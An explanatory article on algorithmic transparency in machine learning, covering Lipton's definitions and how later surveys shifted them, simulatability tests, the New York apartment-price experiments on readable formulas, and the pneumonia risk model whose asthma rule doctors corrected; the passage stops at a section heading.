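# Algorithmic transparency: predicting how a model responds to changed inputs and where it errs

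## What algorithmic transparency means

Algorithmic transparency is the degree to which a user can predict how a model's output changes with its input and reason about the model's errors. A loan model is somewhat transparent to a loan officer if she can tell that a larger deposit would turn a refusal into an approval. It is more transparent if she also knows that it tends to make mistakes on applicants with irregular incomes. Machine learning researchers have used the phrase inconsistently, and in law and journalism it usually means something else.

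In public policy, algorithmic transparency is the principle that people affected by an algorithm should know that it is being used and what goes into it. Nicholas Diakopoulos and Michael Koliska gave the phrase this sense in 2016, writing about the algorithms that select content for digital news services, though the demand for such disclosure goes back to the automated credit scoring of the 1970s. The principle does not require the inputs to be fair or anyone to understand what the algorithm does with them. Kim and Doshi-Velez's *Machine Learning Techniques for Accountability* lists transparency, meaning openness about data, process and software, and interpretable models as separate ways of holding AI systems to account. If a company publishes its source code, as X has done with its recommendation system, readers may still be unable to predict how the system will behave.

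### Models, parameters and errors

Here, a model is a function that takes an input x, usually a list of numbers called features, and returns an output ŷ. The output also depends on the model's parameters θ, which are numbers learned in training. Grabocka (2017), in a university lecture on deep learning, writes this as ŷ = f(x, θ). Training requires examples whose true value y is known. A loss function turns the gap between y and ŷ into a single number, and the training procedure looks for the θ that minimizes the total loss over the examples.

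An error is a difference between a model's output and the correct answer. If a model prices a house at 600,000 euros and the house sells for 500,000, the error is 100,000 euros. For a classifier, a model that picks a category, each output is either right or wrong. The classifier's error boundary is the line between the inputs it gets right and those it gets wrong.

The simplest model in wide use is the linear model, which multiplies each feature by a fixed number, its coefficient, and adds the results to a constant, giving ŷ = θ₀ + θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + … . A deep neural network passes its input through many layers of such sums, with a nonlinear step after each, and can have billions of parameters. A model's internals are its code, parameters and intermediate computations. A model is a black box if its user can see its inputs and outputs but cannot see its internals or cannot make sense of them.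 A network can therefore remain a black box even after its parameters are published.

### Lipton's three notions

The machine-learning use of the term goes back to a workshop paper, *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016). Lipton complained that researchers called models interpretable without saying what they meant, and he tried to sort out the meanings. He first separated transparency, which concerns how a model works, from post hoc explanation, in which the model itself or another method accounts for an output afterward. He then divided transparency into three kinds, depending on whether a person understands the whole model, its parts, or its training.

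A model as a whole is simulatable if a person can take the input and the parameters and, in reasonable time, work through every calculation that leads to the output. This depends mostly on the model's size, so a linear model with thousands of features can fail the test while a compact neural network does comparatively well.

Decomposability means that each input, parameter and calculation in a model has an intuitive explanation. Lipton warned against trusting such explanations too readily. For example, the coefficient linking vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also has features for old age, infancy or a weak immune system, so interpreting that coefficient alone can mislead.

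Algorithmic transparency, in Lipton's sense, is a property of the learning algorithm and does not involve a user predicting the model's outputs. For a linear model, mathematicians understand the shape of the error surface and can prove that training will converge to a unique solution, even on an unseen dataset. Lipton thought this guarantee gives some confidence in a system that has to retrain itself on new data while in use. Deep learning's training procedures work very well, but Lipton argued that no one could guarantee in advance that they would work on a new problem.

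Lipton also thought that these kinds of transparency could conflict. To perform about as well as a deep network, a linear model often needs heavily engineered features that mean little to a person, whereas the network can use raw ones. Choosing the linear model then increases algorithmic transparency but reduces decomposability.

### How the meaning moved

Three years later, Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019) adopted Lipton's three terms in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a survey of roughly 400 contributions. But they redefined algorithmic transparency as "the ability of the user to understand the process followed by the model" as it turns any given input into an output. Their definition concerns a user's understanding of the model rather than the learning algorithm. They also nested the terms, so that every simulatable model is decomposable and every decomposable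 model is algorithmically transparent. This ordering rules out Lipton's trade-off, in which a deep network can be more decomposable but less algorithmically transparent than another model.

They left the supporting argument unchanged. They wrote that a linear model qualifies because the user can understand and reason about its error surface, and so can understand how the model will act in every situation it may face. The second claim does not follow from the first, and a model with one parameter is enough to show why.

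Suppose a model prices houses from floor area alone: ŷ = θx, with x in units of 50 square metres and prices in units of 100,000 euros. In town A, four houses with x = 1, 2, 3 and 4 have sold for 3, 5, 5 and 8. The total squared error for any choice of θ is

S(θ) = (3 − θ)² + (5 − 2θ)² + (5 − 3θ)² + (8 − 4θ)² = 30(θ − 2)² + 3.

This is a parabola with a single minimum at θ = 2. Training will find it, and anyone can prove that it will, so the model has algorithmic transparency in Lipton's sense. The horizontal axis of the curve, however, is θ and not floor area. As the textbook Dive into Deep Learning explains, once the training data are given, the error depends only on the parameters. With two parameters the curve becomes a bowl, which is where the word "surface" comes from. (The bowl has a single lowest point as long as no feature merely repeats a combination of the others.)

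In town B, houses of the same four sizes sold for 3, 4, 7 and 7. The sum is again the parabola 30(θ − 2)² + 3, so the fitted model is the same.

| Floor area | Model's price | Sale price in town A | Sale price in town B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 m² | 200,000 | 300,000 | 300,000 |
| 100 m² | 400,000 | 500,000 | 400,000 |
| 150 m² | 600,000 | 500,000 | 700,000 |
| 200 m² | 800,000 | 800,000 | 700,000 |

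In town A, the model overprices the 150-square-metre house by 100,000 euros and gets the largest house exactly right. In town B, it underprices the 150-square-metre house by 100,000 euros and overprices the largest by the same amount. Someone who knew everything about the parabola could not tell which town they were in. These houses are in the training data, and the parabola provides even less information about a fifth house outside it.

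"Error surface" can also mean the error as a function of the input, with the parameters held fixed. A user would want this surface because its low regions are the inputs on which the model is reliable. Plotting it requires the true prices of the houses, which can't be learned by inspecting the model's internals. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues seem to have started from the error as a function of the parameters and drawn a conclusion about behaviour across inputs.

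The conclusion holds for this model, in a way. A user can say how the model will act in every situation, because each additional 50 square metres adds 200,000 euros to its prediction. But she reads that off the formula ŷ = 2x, and she could do the same if someone had chosen the 2 at random.

### Usage since then

The newer meaning spread but did not fully displace the older one. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (Belle and Papantonis, 2020) defines algorithmic transparency as the ability to understand the procedure a model follows to generate its output. Its example is k-nearest neighbours, a method that classifies a new item by finding the most similar stored examples and copying their label. This procedure is clear, but Lipton's reason for calling a model algorithmically transparent does not apply to it, because the method stores its examples and fits no parameters,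 so there is no error surface for training to descend.

*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of sixteen methods on 216 datasets, credits Lipton among others for its categories. It reserves algorithmic transparency for models whose mathematical process from input to output is fully open to scrutiny. It includes k-nearest neighbours and naive Bayes, a method that combines the evidence from each feature as if the features were independent. It classifies linear models, Lipton's own example of algorithmic transparency, under decomposability.

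Kieser, Tschisgale and Wulff (2025), in *AI-aided Decision-Making in Education*, again apply the term to the learning algorithm, but in the next sentence they extend it to the algorithm's "decision-making processes", which sounds more like the trained model. They have since added notes to the chapter correcting other parts of their account of Lipton's scheme. The vocabulary is evidently easy to confuse, even for careful people, so a reader who meets the term in a new paper has to check which sense the paper uses.

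### Two abilities

The working definition keeps Barredo Arrieta and colleagues' aim that a user should understand how the model will act. It drops the argument based on the error surface and lists errors separately. It also treats transparency as a matter of degree and as a relation between a model and a particular user, so the same model can be transparent to the engineer who built it and opaque to the person it scores.

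Other writers discuss the predictive half of algorithmic transparency under the name "interpretability". *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (2026) treats a user's ability to predict a model's results as common to informal definitions of interpretability, and states it formally. The definition compares two ways of getting an answer in terms the user understands. One translates the input into those terms and applies the user's mental model, and the other runs the real model on the input and translates its output. If the two answers always match, the user can predict the model. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) adds that such a claim is falsifiable, because researchers can show people unseen inputs and count how often they predict the model's output correctly.

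Predicting how a model responds to changed inputs and reasoning about its errors are different abilities, because reasoning about errors requires facts about the world as well as the model. A buyer who knows that ŷ = 2x can predict how the model will respond to an extra room. To see where it will be wrong, she has to notice that the formula has no term for location and know that houses on the seafront sell for more. Someone may also be able to anticipate errors without being able to predict the model's answers, for example by using an assessor, a separate predictor that estimates in advance whether the model will answer correctly.

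Neither ability requires a user to understand the model's internals. *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,250 people and 25 algorithms for ranking social media posts. Each participant saw a feed ranked by one of the algorithms, without being told how it worked, and practised with feedback. They then predicted which of two new posts the algorithm would rank higher, a task on which guessing would score 50%. The researchers expected people to succeed only when the algorithm tracked something that readily came to mind, its behaviour fit a single concept, and the person and the algorithm would apply that concept in the same way. Accuracy averaged 85% when all three conditions held and 54% when at least one did not. The predictable algorithms included both a simple count of likes and a deep-learning score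 for severe toxicity, while one of the unpredictable algorithms only compared the share of commas in each post's punctuation.

Anyone told about the commas could predict that ranking perfectly, so the experiment measures what people work out from examples, not what they could do with a description. Participants can also predict scores accurately without knowing anything about where the model fails. A participant who predicts a toxicity score by judging the toxicity herself will be right wherever her judgement matches the model's score. If her judgement is sound, the posts she gets wrong are the ones the model scored wrongly. Popowski and colleagues note that earlier work found predicting an AI system's behaviour and detecting its errors to be distinct tasks.

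A developer debugging a model wants to know which change in the input produces a strange output and which other inputs will trigger the same fault, since fixing one case at a time may never end. Someone deciding when to rely on a model mainly needs to predict where it errs. Lipton argues that it matters which examples a model gets right, as well as how often it is right. If it errs only where people err too, handing a decision over to it carries no expected loss, but if it fails on cases that people find easy, there may always be a reason to keep a person watching. Predicting errors matters most for inputs that are out of distribution, meaning different in kind from the training data, because a good average score on familiar cases is little evidence of how the model will perform on them.

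To contest a model's decision, a person needs to know both how the model responds to changed inputs and where it errs. A rejected applicant who disputes one of her recorded details needs to show that the true value would have changed the result. If she argues instead that the model is unsuited to people like her, she needs some understanding of its errors. Lipton argued that an explanation would be useful for this purpose only if its claims could be proven false and the decision could change if they were.

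Predictability can also make a model easier to game, as Lipton illustrated with consumer credit scores. People who know that a lower debt ratio raises their score can ask for a higher credit limit without changing their spending. Their score then rises even though they are no more able to repay, which makes it a worse guide to who will repay.

### Testing for prediction

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) proposed the two kinds of test that researchers use to measure the first ability. In forward simulation, a person or program must predict the model's output for a given input. In counterfactual simulation, the person or program sees an input and the model's output for it, then must predict the output for a changed version of that input, called a counterfactual input.

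That second definition revises an earlier one by Doshi-Velez and Kim, who had asked people to find a change that would produce a desired output, which is closer to what a refused applicant would ask. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, instead had people predict the output for an edit that the experimenters supplied, because asking participants to invent edits does not scale well. Researchers still use this version, and *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) gives the same pair of definitions. In this tradition, a model is "simulatable" if a person can predict its outputs by any method, whereas Lipton's simulatability required the person to work through the calculations.

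Most simulation tests exist to judge explanations. Experimenters compare how accurately participants predict the model's output with and without an explanation, and the increase is called the simulatability gain. Faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reflects what determined the output, is a separate property, and an explanation can sound convincing without it. Participants are scored against the model's output rather than the true answer, so someone who correctly predicts a wrong output gets full marks. Simulation therefore measures the ability to predict how a model responds, and is at best indirect evidence of the ability to predict where it errs.

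A user who can run a model still needs to be able to predict its outputs, because each run gives the output for only one input. She can't run every input either. A model with thirty yes-or-no features has more than a billion possible inputs, and each further feature doubles the number. Doshi-Velez and Kim make the same point about safety. For a complex task, nobody can list every scenario in which a system may fail, and computing the output for every input may be infeasible. Runs can help a user learn to predict a model, as they did for the participants who learned a ranking rule from a few dozen posts. But a user who has run the house-price model a thousand times without noticing that the price is proportional to the area still has to run it again for the next house, and that run gives her only the model's price, which may differ from what the house sells for.

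## An apartment-price formula that people could read

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested people on a real formula hardly longer than the toy example ŷ = 2x. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, they fitted a linear model to the prices of apartments sold on New York's Upper West Side between 2013 and 2015, and ran four experiments with 3,800 people to find out how seeing the formula affected them. Linear models are the standard example in the usual definition of algorithmic transparency, so a short linear formula ought to be close to the best case for transparency.

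### Working the formula by hand

The shorter of the study's two models uses only the number of bathrooms and the floor area:

price in dollars = 350,000 × bathrooms + 1,000 × square feet − 260,000

The researchers rounded the coefficients to make them easier to read. The model explains 82% of the variance in sale prices.

For a flat with one bathroom and 750 square feet, the formula gives 350,000 + 750,000 − 260,000 = $840,000. With a second bathroom and the same floor area, it gives 700,000 + 750,000 − 260,000 = $1,190,000. A reader can get the second price without redoing the sum, because the formula adds $350,000 for each extra bathroom, whatever the flat's size.

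A logistic model is less convenient because it passes a similar sum through an S-shaped curve. Its coefficients still show the direction of a change in output at a glance, but the size of the change depends on the starting point. *Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?* (2024) describes an experiment in which people had to predict both direction and size for a linear model and for a logistic one.

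The apartment study's appendix lists real flats matching both descriptions above, and others useful for comparison. The researchers made up the last two flats in this table, so those have no sale price.

| Bedrooms | Bathrooms | Square feet | Formula's price | Sale price |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 750 | $840,000 | $849,000 |
| 1 | 2 | 750 | $1,190,000 | $649,000 |
| 2 | 1 | 1,240 | $1,330,000 | $999,000 |
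| 2 | 2 | 1,240 | $1,680,000 | $1,700,000 |
| 3 | 2 | 1,530 | $1,970,000 | $2,530,000 |
| 1 | 3 | 726 | $1,516,000 | none |
| 1 | 3 | 350 | $1,140,000 | none |

The formula has no term for bedrooms, so a second bathroom adds $350,000 to a one-bedroom flat, where few buyers need it, just as it does to a three-bedroom family flat. For a one-bedroom flat of 726 square feet, the formula gives $816,000 with one bathroom and $1,516,000 with three. The two extra bathrooms add $700,000 even though they reduce the living space. Anyone who knows a little about flats can conclude that the model will overprice those with more bathrooms than bedrooms. In the 350-square-foot flat, the bathrooms contribute three times as much to the price as the floor area does.

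The study's second linear model has the same fault. It uses eight features, including bedrooms, but each has a separate term, and it prices the 726-square-foot flat at $1,475,960. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues attribute the error to the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms, which neither model includes and which a sum of separate terms can't represent.

The one real flat of this kind sold for $541,000 less than the formula's price and $200,000 less than the one-bathroom flat of the same size, which supports the reasoning. But this is only one sale, and the flat spent 225 days on the market, so it may have had other faults. The reasoning also doesn't catch every error. The three-bedroom flat in the table has an ordinary layout, yet the formula missed its price by $560,000. That error is larger in dollars than the odd flat's, though much smaller as a share of the sale price (22% against 83%),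 and a reader could not have predicted it from the coefficients.

### One model shown in four ways

To isolate the effect of the display, the researchers showed everyone the same flats and, with one exception, the same model prices. Four groups saw a model with either two or eight features and with its coefficients either visible or hidden. A fifth group worked without a model. To make the two models agree, the researchers gave them the same constant and the same coefficients for bathrooms and floor area, then chose ordinary flats on which the two prices matched to the nearest $100,000. Every participant could see all eight facts about each flat, including those the two-feature model left out.

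For the first experiment, the researchers recruited 1,250 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and randomly assigned about 250 to each group. Participants practised on ten flats, learning each one's true sale price after estimating it. They then judged twelve new flats without feedback. For each, they guessed the model's prediction, saw the actual prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the sale price.

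The gap between a participant's guess at the model's price and the model's actual price measures forward simulation. The gap between her own estimate of the flat's price and the model's price shows how closely she followed the model. On the first ten flats, following the model generally made sense because it was more accurate than the participants. The last two flats were the real one with two bathrooms, on which the two models disagreed, and the made-up one with three bathrooms in 726 square feet. Here the model's price was far too high, so the researchers took a large gap between the participant's estimate and the model's price as a sign that she had noticed the mistake and corrected for it.

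The researchers registered their hypotheses before collecting the data. They expected people with the short, visible formula to predict the model's output best and to follow it more closely than people with the eight-feature black box. For the unusual flats, they predicted only that the groups would differ, though they suspected that a visible formula would help people catch the model's mistakes.

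### Better predictions, worse corrections

People who saw the two-feature formula did predict the model best (t(994) = −12.06, p < 0.001). The averages for the ten ordinary flats come from the version of the study published in 2021:

| Display | Error in guessing the model's price | Distance of own estimate from the model's price | Error of own estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two features, visible | $132,000 | $155,000 | $233,000 |
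| Eight features, visible | $261,000 | $164,000 | $248,000 |
| Two features, hidden | $206,000 | $144,000 | $232,000 |
| Eight features, hidden | $239,000 | $151,000 | $234,000 |
| No model | – | – | $331,000 |

Showing the coefficients helped only when there were two. People who saw all eight predicted the model's output less accurately than people who saw none, and this happened again in the second experiment. Even the best group was off by $132,000, although they could have worked out the exact answer with a pocket calculator. Rounding can account for at most $50,000 of that error, so many of them were probably estimating instead of calculating.

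People did not follow the short visible formula more closely than the eight-feature black box (t(994) = 0.67, p = 0.5). If anything, they strayed slightly further from the model's price when they could see the coefficients, a small effect reported in the study's appendix (F(1, 994) = 5.83, p = 0.016). Both models' errors on those ten flats average about $180,000, so the typical participant would have done better by copying the model's price.

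Surprisingly, people who could see the models' coefficients corrected the price of the three-bathroom flat less than people who could not (F(1, 994) = 8.81, p = 0.003). The models priced the flat at about $1.5 million. The two groups who could see coefficients gave average estimates of $1.48 million and $1.38 million, while the two groups who could not see them gave $1.36 million and $1.25 million.

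The evidence from the real two-bathroom flat is more mixed. The groups did not differ significantly in how far they moved from the model's price (p = 0.379), but people with visible coefficients ended up further from the true sale price (F(1, 994) = 31.98, p < 0.001). The results may differ because the first measure does not distinguish estimates above the model's price from those below it. People who had no model did best on this flat.

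Unfamiliar New York prices might have confused the participants, so the researchers repeated the experiment with 750 new people and divided the prices by ten. This time they registered a prediction that visible coefficients would make people worse at correcting mistakes, especially on the more unusual flat. The effect appeared again for the three-bathroom flat (t(594) = −4.16, p < 0.001) but fell just short of significance for the two-bathroom flat (p = 0.069). The short visible formula was again the easiest to predict, but people still followed it no more closely than the others.

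People can therefore predict a model's output without noticing that it is wrong. Working through the formula for the three-bathroom flat only reproduces the model's $1.5 million, mistake included. The coefficients did contain a clue, since the researchers designed the odd flats after noticing how much the model adds for a bathroom. But the researchers were looking for a mistake, while the participants were trying to work out a price.

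### Why seeing the formula might get in the way

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect information overload. Coefficients put more numbers on the screen, and people busy with those may overlook an odd fact about the flat. The researchers also suspect anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to drift toward a number already in view. In the first two experiments, that number was the participant's own guess at the model's price, so participants who predicted an inflated price more accurately had a higher anchor. Those who couldn't see the coefficients apparently assumed that the model would allow for the odd layout, so they guessed below its actual price and had a more reasonable anchor.

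This explanation came from the third experiment, in which the difference disappeared. The researchers had 1,000 new participants price all twelve flats before hearing about any model. They then saw the model's price next to their own first estimate and revised their estimate, without ever having to guess what the model would predict. People with visible coefficients corrected the model about as much as the others did, on both the two-bathroom flat (p = 0.337) and the three-bathroom flat (p = 0.847).

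The main purpose of that experiment was to measure in another way how closely people follow a model. Weight of advice is the share of the distance to the model's price that a person moves after seeing it:

weight of advice = |u₂ − u₁| / |m − u₁|

Here u₁ is the participant's first estimate, u₂ her final one and m the model's price. Someone who starts at $900,000, sees a price of $1.5 million and settles on $1.2 million gives the model's price a weight of 0.5. The weight people gave to the short visible formula did not differ significantly from the weight they gave to the eight-feature black box either (p = 0.205). Nor did people give more weight to the black box's prices when the researchers labelled them as coming from a "Human Expert".

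A small pilot had shown why participants needed to make all their first estimates before seeing the model. Pilot participants saw the model after each flat, and those shown the short formula began to make first estimates closer to the model's prices than other people's were, before seeing those prices (t(239) = −3.42, p < 0.001). They had apparently learned the coefficients. That is useful for an ordinary flat, but when the formula overprices a flat, someone who has learned it is likely to overestimate the price too.

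In the third experiment, participants both studied the flats first and skipped the guessing step. The fourth experiment dropped only the guessing, so participants no longer had their guess as an anchor. Its 800 new participants all used the two-feature model, with or without visible coefficients. Half of them also saw a notice above each odd flat that pointed out its "unusual combination of # Bedrooms and # Bathrooms" and asked them to take it into account. Both odd flats were made up, and the second had three bathrooms in 350 square feet.

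| | Three bathrooms, 726 sq ft | Three bathrooms, 350 sq ft |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Formula's price | $1.52 million | $1.14 million |
| Visible coefficients, no notice | $1.43 million | $1.03 million |
| Hidden coefficients, no notice | $1.32 million | $0.92 million |
| Visible coefficients, notice | $1.27 million | $0.89 million |
| Hidden coefficients, notice | $1.27 million | $0.84 million |

Without the notice, people again corrected less on both flats when they saw the coefficients (p < 0.001 for each). With the notice, the difference disappeared on the larger flat (p = 0.996) and was no longer significant on the smaller one (p = 0.101). Anchoring on a guess can't fully explain the effect, which persisted when nobody made such a guess.

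Information overload could explain these results, but the experiments do not establish that it does. Two coefficients and a constant are little to take in. Eight coefficients take up much more of the screen, yet the researchers saw no strong effect of the number of features on how well people caught mistakes. Perhaps people find a price more reasonable when they can see how it was calculated, and a notice about the bathrooms would counter that too. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023) gives this idea some support. When explanations were easy to understand, its participants tended to read things into them that were not there, though they were more alert to this with logistic regression models than with decision trees.

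### What a warning can do

The notice removed the difference between the groups, but most of the error remained. People who saw it still valued the 726-square-foot flat at $1.27 million. The formula gives $816,000 for the same flat with one bathroom, and the real two-bathroom flat of nearly the same size sold for $649,000.

The researchers also knew which flats to flag because they had deliberately chosen unusual ones. For real use, they suggest training a second model to detect outliers. But unusual inputs are not always the ones with large errors. The second model would probably miss the three-bedroom flat that the formula underpriced by $560,000, and it might flag unusual flats that the formula prices well.

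Users would also have to work out what it means when a flat has no notice. Guo and Spiess (2026), in *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making*, develop a theory of a related tool, an algorithm that picks out a few facts about each case for a person with limited attention. In their theory, a sophisticated user considers how the algorithm chose those facts, while a naive user reacts only to the facts. By the same reasoning, a sophisticated user of outlier notices would take some reassurance from an unflagged flat, depending on how reliably the detector had flagged outliers in the past.

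Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also suggest asking people for their own estimate before they see the model, and showing the coefficients only on request. The third experiment gives some support to the first suggestion. The second would still let anyone check the formula, but no participant in these experiments had that option.

### How far the result carries

All four experiments used linear regression, flats from one neighbourhood, and laypeople who earned a fixed fee of between $1 and $2.50 regardless of accuracy. Each experiment included only two unusual flats, and the three used across the experiments all had too many bathrooms. People can spot this kind of mistake by looking at the flat. A visible formula would probably be more helpful for finding a mistake in the coefficients, such as a lower price for a larger floor area, but the experiments included no such case. The researchers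 also inferred what participants had noticed from the prices they gave, and never asked them where they thought the model would go wrong.

Later experiments have mostly tested whether people rely on a readable model, and their findings agree with the original result. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) had 280 people predict hourly demand for rental bikes. Their model was a generalized additive model, which replaces each coefficient with a curve and adds up the results. Among participants who had to decide whether to use the model, 63.9% of those who saw the curves chose it, compared with 60.2% of those who didn't (p = 0.72). The average error was 109 bikes with the curves and 116 without (p = 0.09). Neither difference was statistically significant. The researchers calculated that detecting an effect that small would take 1,289 participants,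 so their study can't rule out a modest benefit. Letting people adjust the model's prediction by up to 50 bikes had a much larger effect, raising the share who chose it from 51% to 74%.

In *The risk of algorithm transparency*, Lehmann, Haubitz and colleagues (2022) likewise gave people identical advice from algorithms that differed in transparency. They conclude that the effect of transparency on the use of advice depends on the algorithm's complexity.

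The closest thing to an outside replication seems to be an experiment in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (Dinu, Bigham and Kolter, 2020). It also gave Mechanical Turk workers, 796 of them, a housing task, but it asked about errors. Participants saw bar charts of the most important features in two models of Airbnb prices, one trained on New York listings and the other on Los Angeles listings, and had to say which would be more accurate on New York listings. The number of features shown, from 1 to 19, had no detectable effect. Participants who saw the real weights of one kind of linear model chose correctly 51% of the time, compared with 54% for those who saw the weights of a second kind and 55% for those who saw random numbers. A fuller statistical analysis did favour one of the linear models on one version of the data, but the same model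 performed worst on the other version. Dinu and colleagues accept the apartment results, but doubt that being able to predict a model's outputs is a good stand-in for understanding it more generally.

Transparency has helped in more specialised work. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) tested AI assistance for detecting arousals, which are brief disturbances of sleep. On a score that penalises both missed events and false alarms, transparent assistance beat black-box assistance by an average of 18%. The gain was largest, at about 30%, when people used the AI for quality control. This resembles the third apartment experiment, in which people formed a judgement before they saw the model. But the benefit was not significant for total counts of arousals, and the task differs from pricing flats in too many ways for a comparison to show why transparency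 helped.

Telling people which facts a model uses may help them more than showing them its coefficients. In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026) had people forecast demand for 20 products with an algorithm's help. People tended to take a weighted average of the algorithm's forecast and their own, but they would have done better to adjust the algorithm's forecast only for what it could not know. Telling them which features the algorithm used cut their errors by 25%, even though the algorithm remained a black box. A further intervention, which steered them away from averaging altogether, cut errors by 34%. The two-feature formula's list of features also reveals its mistake, because bedrooms are missing from it.

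Designers can also show people the model's past errors. In *Comparables XAI* (2026), participants estimated values such as house prices with an AI's help, and some saw similar cases with the AI's predictions and the actual values. Less technical participants struggled when the display used linear regression factors. But some participants noticed that the AI had erred in the same direction on several of the similar cases, and one raised an estimate because the AI had priced all of those cases too low.

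## A pneumonia risk model and its asthma rule

In the mid-1990s, a group of doctors and computer scientists in Pittsburgh found a dangerous mistake in one of their models by reading it. Unlike the laypeople who left the apartment formula's mistakes uncorrected, they had medical knowledge and could change their models. Their project aimed to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those patients and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the project, which Rich Caruana had worked on, and then applies a newer kind of readable model to the same data.

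### A rule that doctors could read

One of the project's learning programs produced if-then rules. Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995) give two examples in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*: a patient under 23 with a blood oxygen pressure above 47.5 is at low risk, and a patient with a systolic blood pressure below 60 is at high risk. When rules gave conflicting predictions for a patient, the program added up the strengths of the rules for each prediction.

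On one of the project's datasets, the program also learned that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. The pattern was in the data, though it sounded wrong to anyone with medical training. Hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the rule to send asthmatics home would have denied them the care that lowered their risk.

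The project's most accurate models were neural networks. Nobody could read what the networks had learned, but they were trained on the same patients, so the researchers assumed they had picked up the asthma pattern too. The researchers knew several ways to fix that, such as retraining without the asthmatic patients, but they were more worried about mistakes they had not found. If pregnant women with pneumonia also received unusually intensive care, for example, a network might learn that pregnancy lowers risk and recommend sending them home. The group therefore chose logistic regression for use with patients. It had also learned the asthma pattern, but they could correct that by changing one coefficient to zero or a positive number.

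A doctor could read the rule learner's rules one at a time and remove a bad one, but there were too many for her to work out a patient's result in her head. Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997) report rule sets of between 90 and 427 rules in *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*.

The researchers also knew about the general danger. Their larger dataset contained only hospital patients, and both papers warn that using it to choose patients for home treatment requires an assumption: anyone with a very low risk of dying in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. Asthmatics break that assumption. Someone who knew how the data had been collected could expect errors of this kind, and the rules then showed which patients they would affect. (Neither paper mentions the asthma rule, so the story rests on Caruana's later account.)

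### How much accuracy was at stake

Caruana and colleagues measure accuracy by AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. The figures for the smaller dataset come from *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005). Their models predicted severe complications and some intensive-care admissions as well as deaths, so the two columns are not comparable.

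| Model | Smaller dataset (2,287 patients) | Larger dataset (14,199 patients) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic regression | 0.774 | 0.843 |
| Rule learner | 0.851 | – |
| Best neural network | 0.863 | about 0.86 |
| Random forest | – | 0.846 |
| Boosted trees | – | 0.849 |
| Additive model | – | 0.854 |
| Additive model with pairs | – | 0.858 |

The gap between 0.77 and 0.86 that Caruana and colleagues cite on the smaller dataset may overstate how much accuracy the group gave up. Logistic regression had scored 0.828 when it learned from 1,200 patients, and the 2005 study suggests that its score may have dropped to 0.77 with 1,601 because of how its variables were selected. The rule learner was not significantly worse than the best network.

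On the larger dataset, from which the later model also learned the asthma pattern, the network outperformed logistic regression by only about 0.02. The 1997 study compared eight methods on these patients by counting how many predicted survivors had died. Over the range it examined, their error rates were all within one percentage point of each other.

### A model made of curves

The newer model is a generalized additive model with pairwise interactions, or GA2M:

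g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here y is 1 if the patient dies and 0 if she survives, so E[y] is her probability of death, p. The function g converts p to log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which Caruana and colleagues call a risk score. The constant β₀ sets the baseline. Each fⱼ is a shape function, a curve showing how much each value of feature j adds to or subtracts from the score. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line.

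Each fᵢⱼ does the same for two features together, and a heat map can display it. The apartment formula lacked a term of this kind for bathrooms and bedrooms. The training program first fits the single-feature curves, then looks for pairs that account for the remaining errors. The pneumonia model has 46 features and uses 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs.

This table shows the scores for an 82-year-old woman with asthma who is breathing 40 times a minute. Her age score comes from the published curve, and the baseline corresponds to a death rate of about 10%. All the other scores are illustrative.

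| Term | As recorded | Breathing rate of 24 | Asthma term deleted | Asthma term redrawn |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | −2.20 | −2.20 | −2.20 | −2.20 |
| Age | +0.20 | +0.20 | +0.20 | +0.20 |
| Asthma | −0.40 | −0.40 | 0 | +0.40 |
| Breathing rate | +0.40 | −0.10 | +0.40 | +0.40 |
| Age and breathing rate together | +0.10 | 0 | +0.10 | +0.10 |
| All other terms | −0.30 | −0.30 | −0.30 | −0.30 |
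| Risk score | −2.20 | −2.80 | −1.80 | −1.40 |
| Probability of death | 10.0% | 5.7% | 14.2% | 19.8% |

To see how the prediction would change if the patient breathed more slowly, a doctor reads the breathing curve at 24 instead of 40 and checks any heat maps that include breathing rate. The score falls by 0.60, which multiplies the odds of death by 0.55. The probability of death is 1 / (1 + e^−score), so it falls from 10.0% to 5.7%.

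The last two columns show the two repairs that Caruana and colleagues suggest for the asthma term. The doctor can delete the term or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk, and neither repair requires retraining. Every term averages zero across the training patients, so deleting one doesn't change the average score. Much like a programmer debugging a program, the doctor finds the part responsible for a bad output and changes it, which corrects the same fault for every asthmatic patient.

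### Other suspicious patterns

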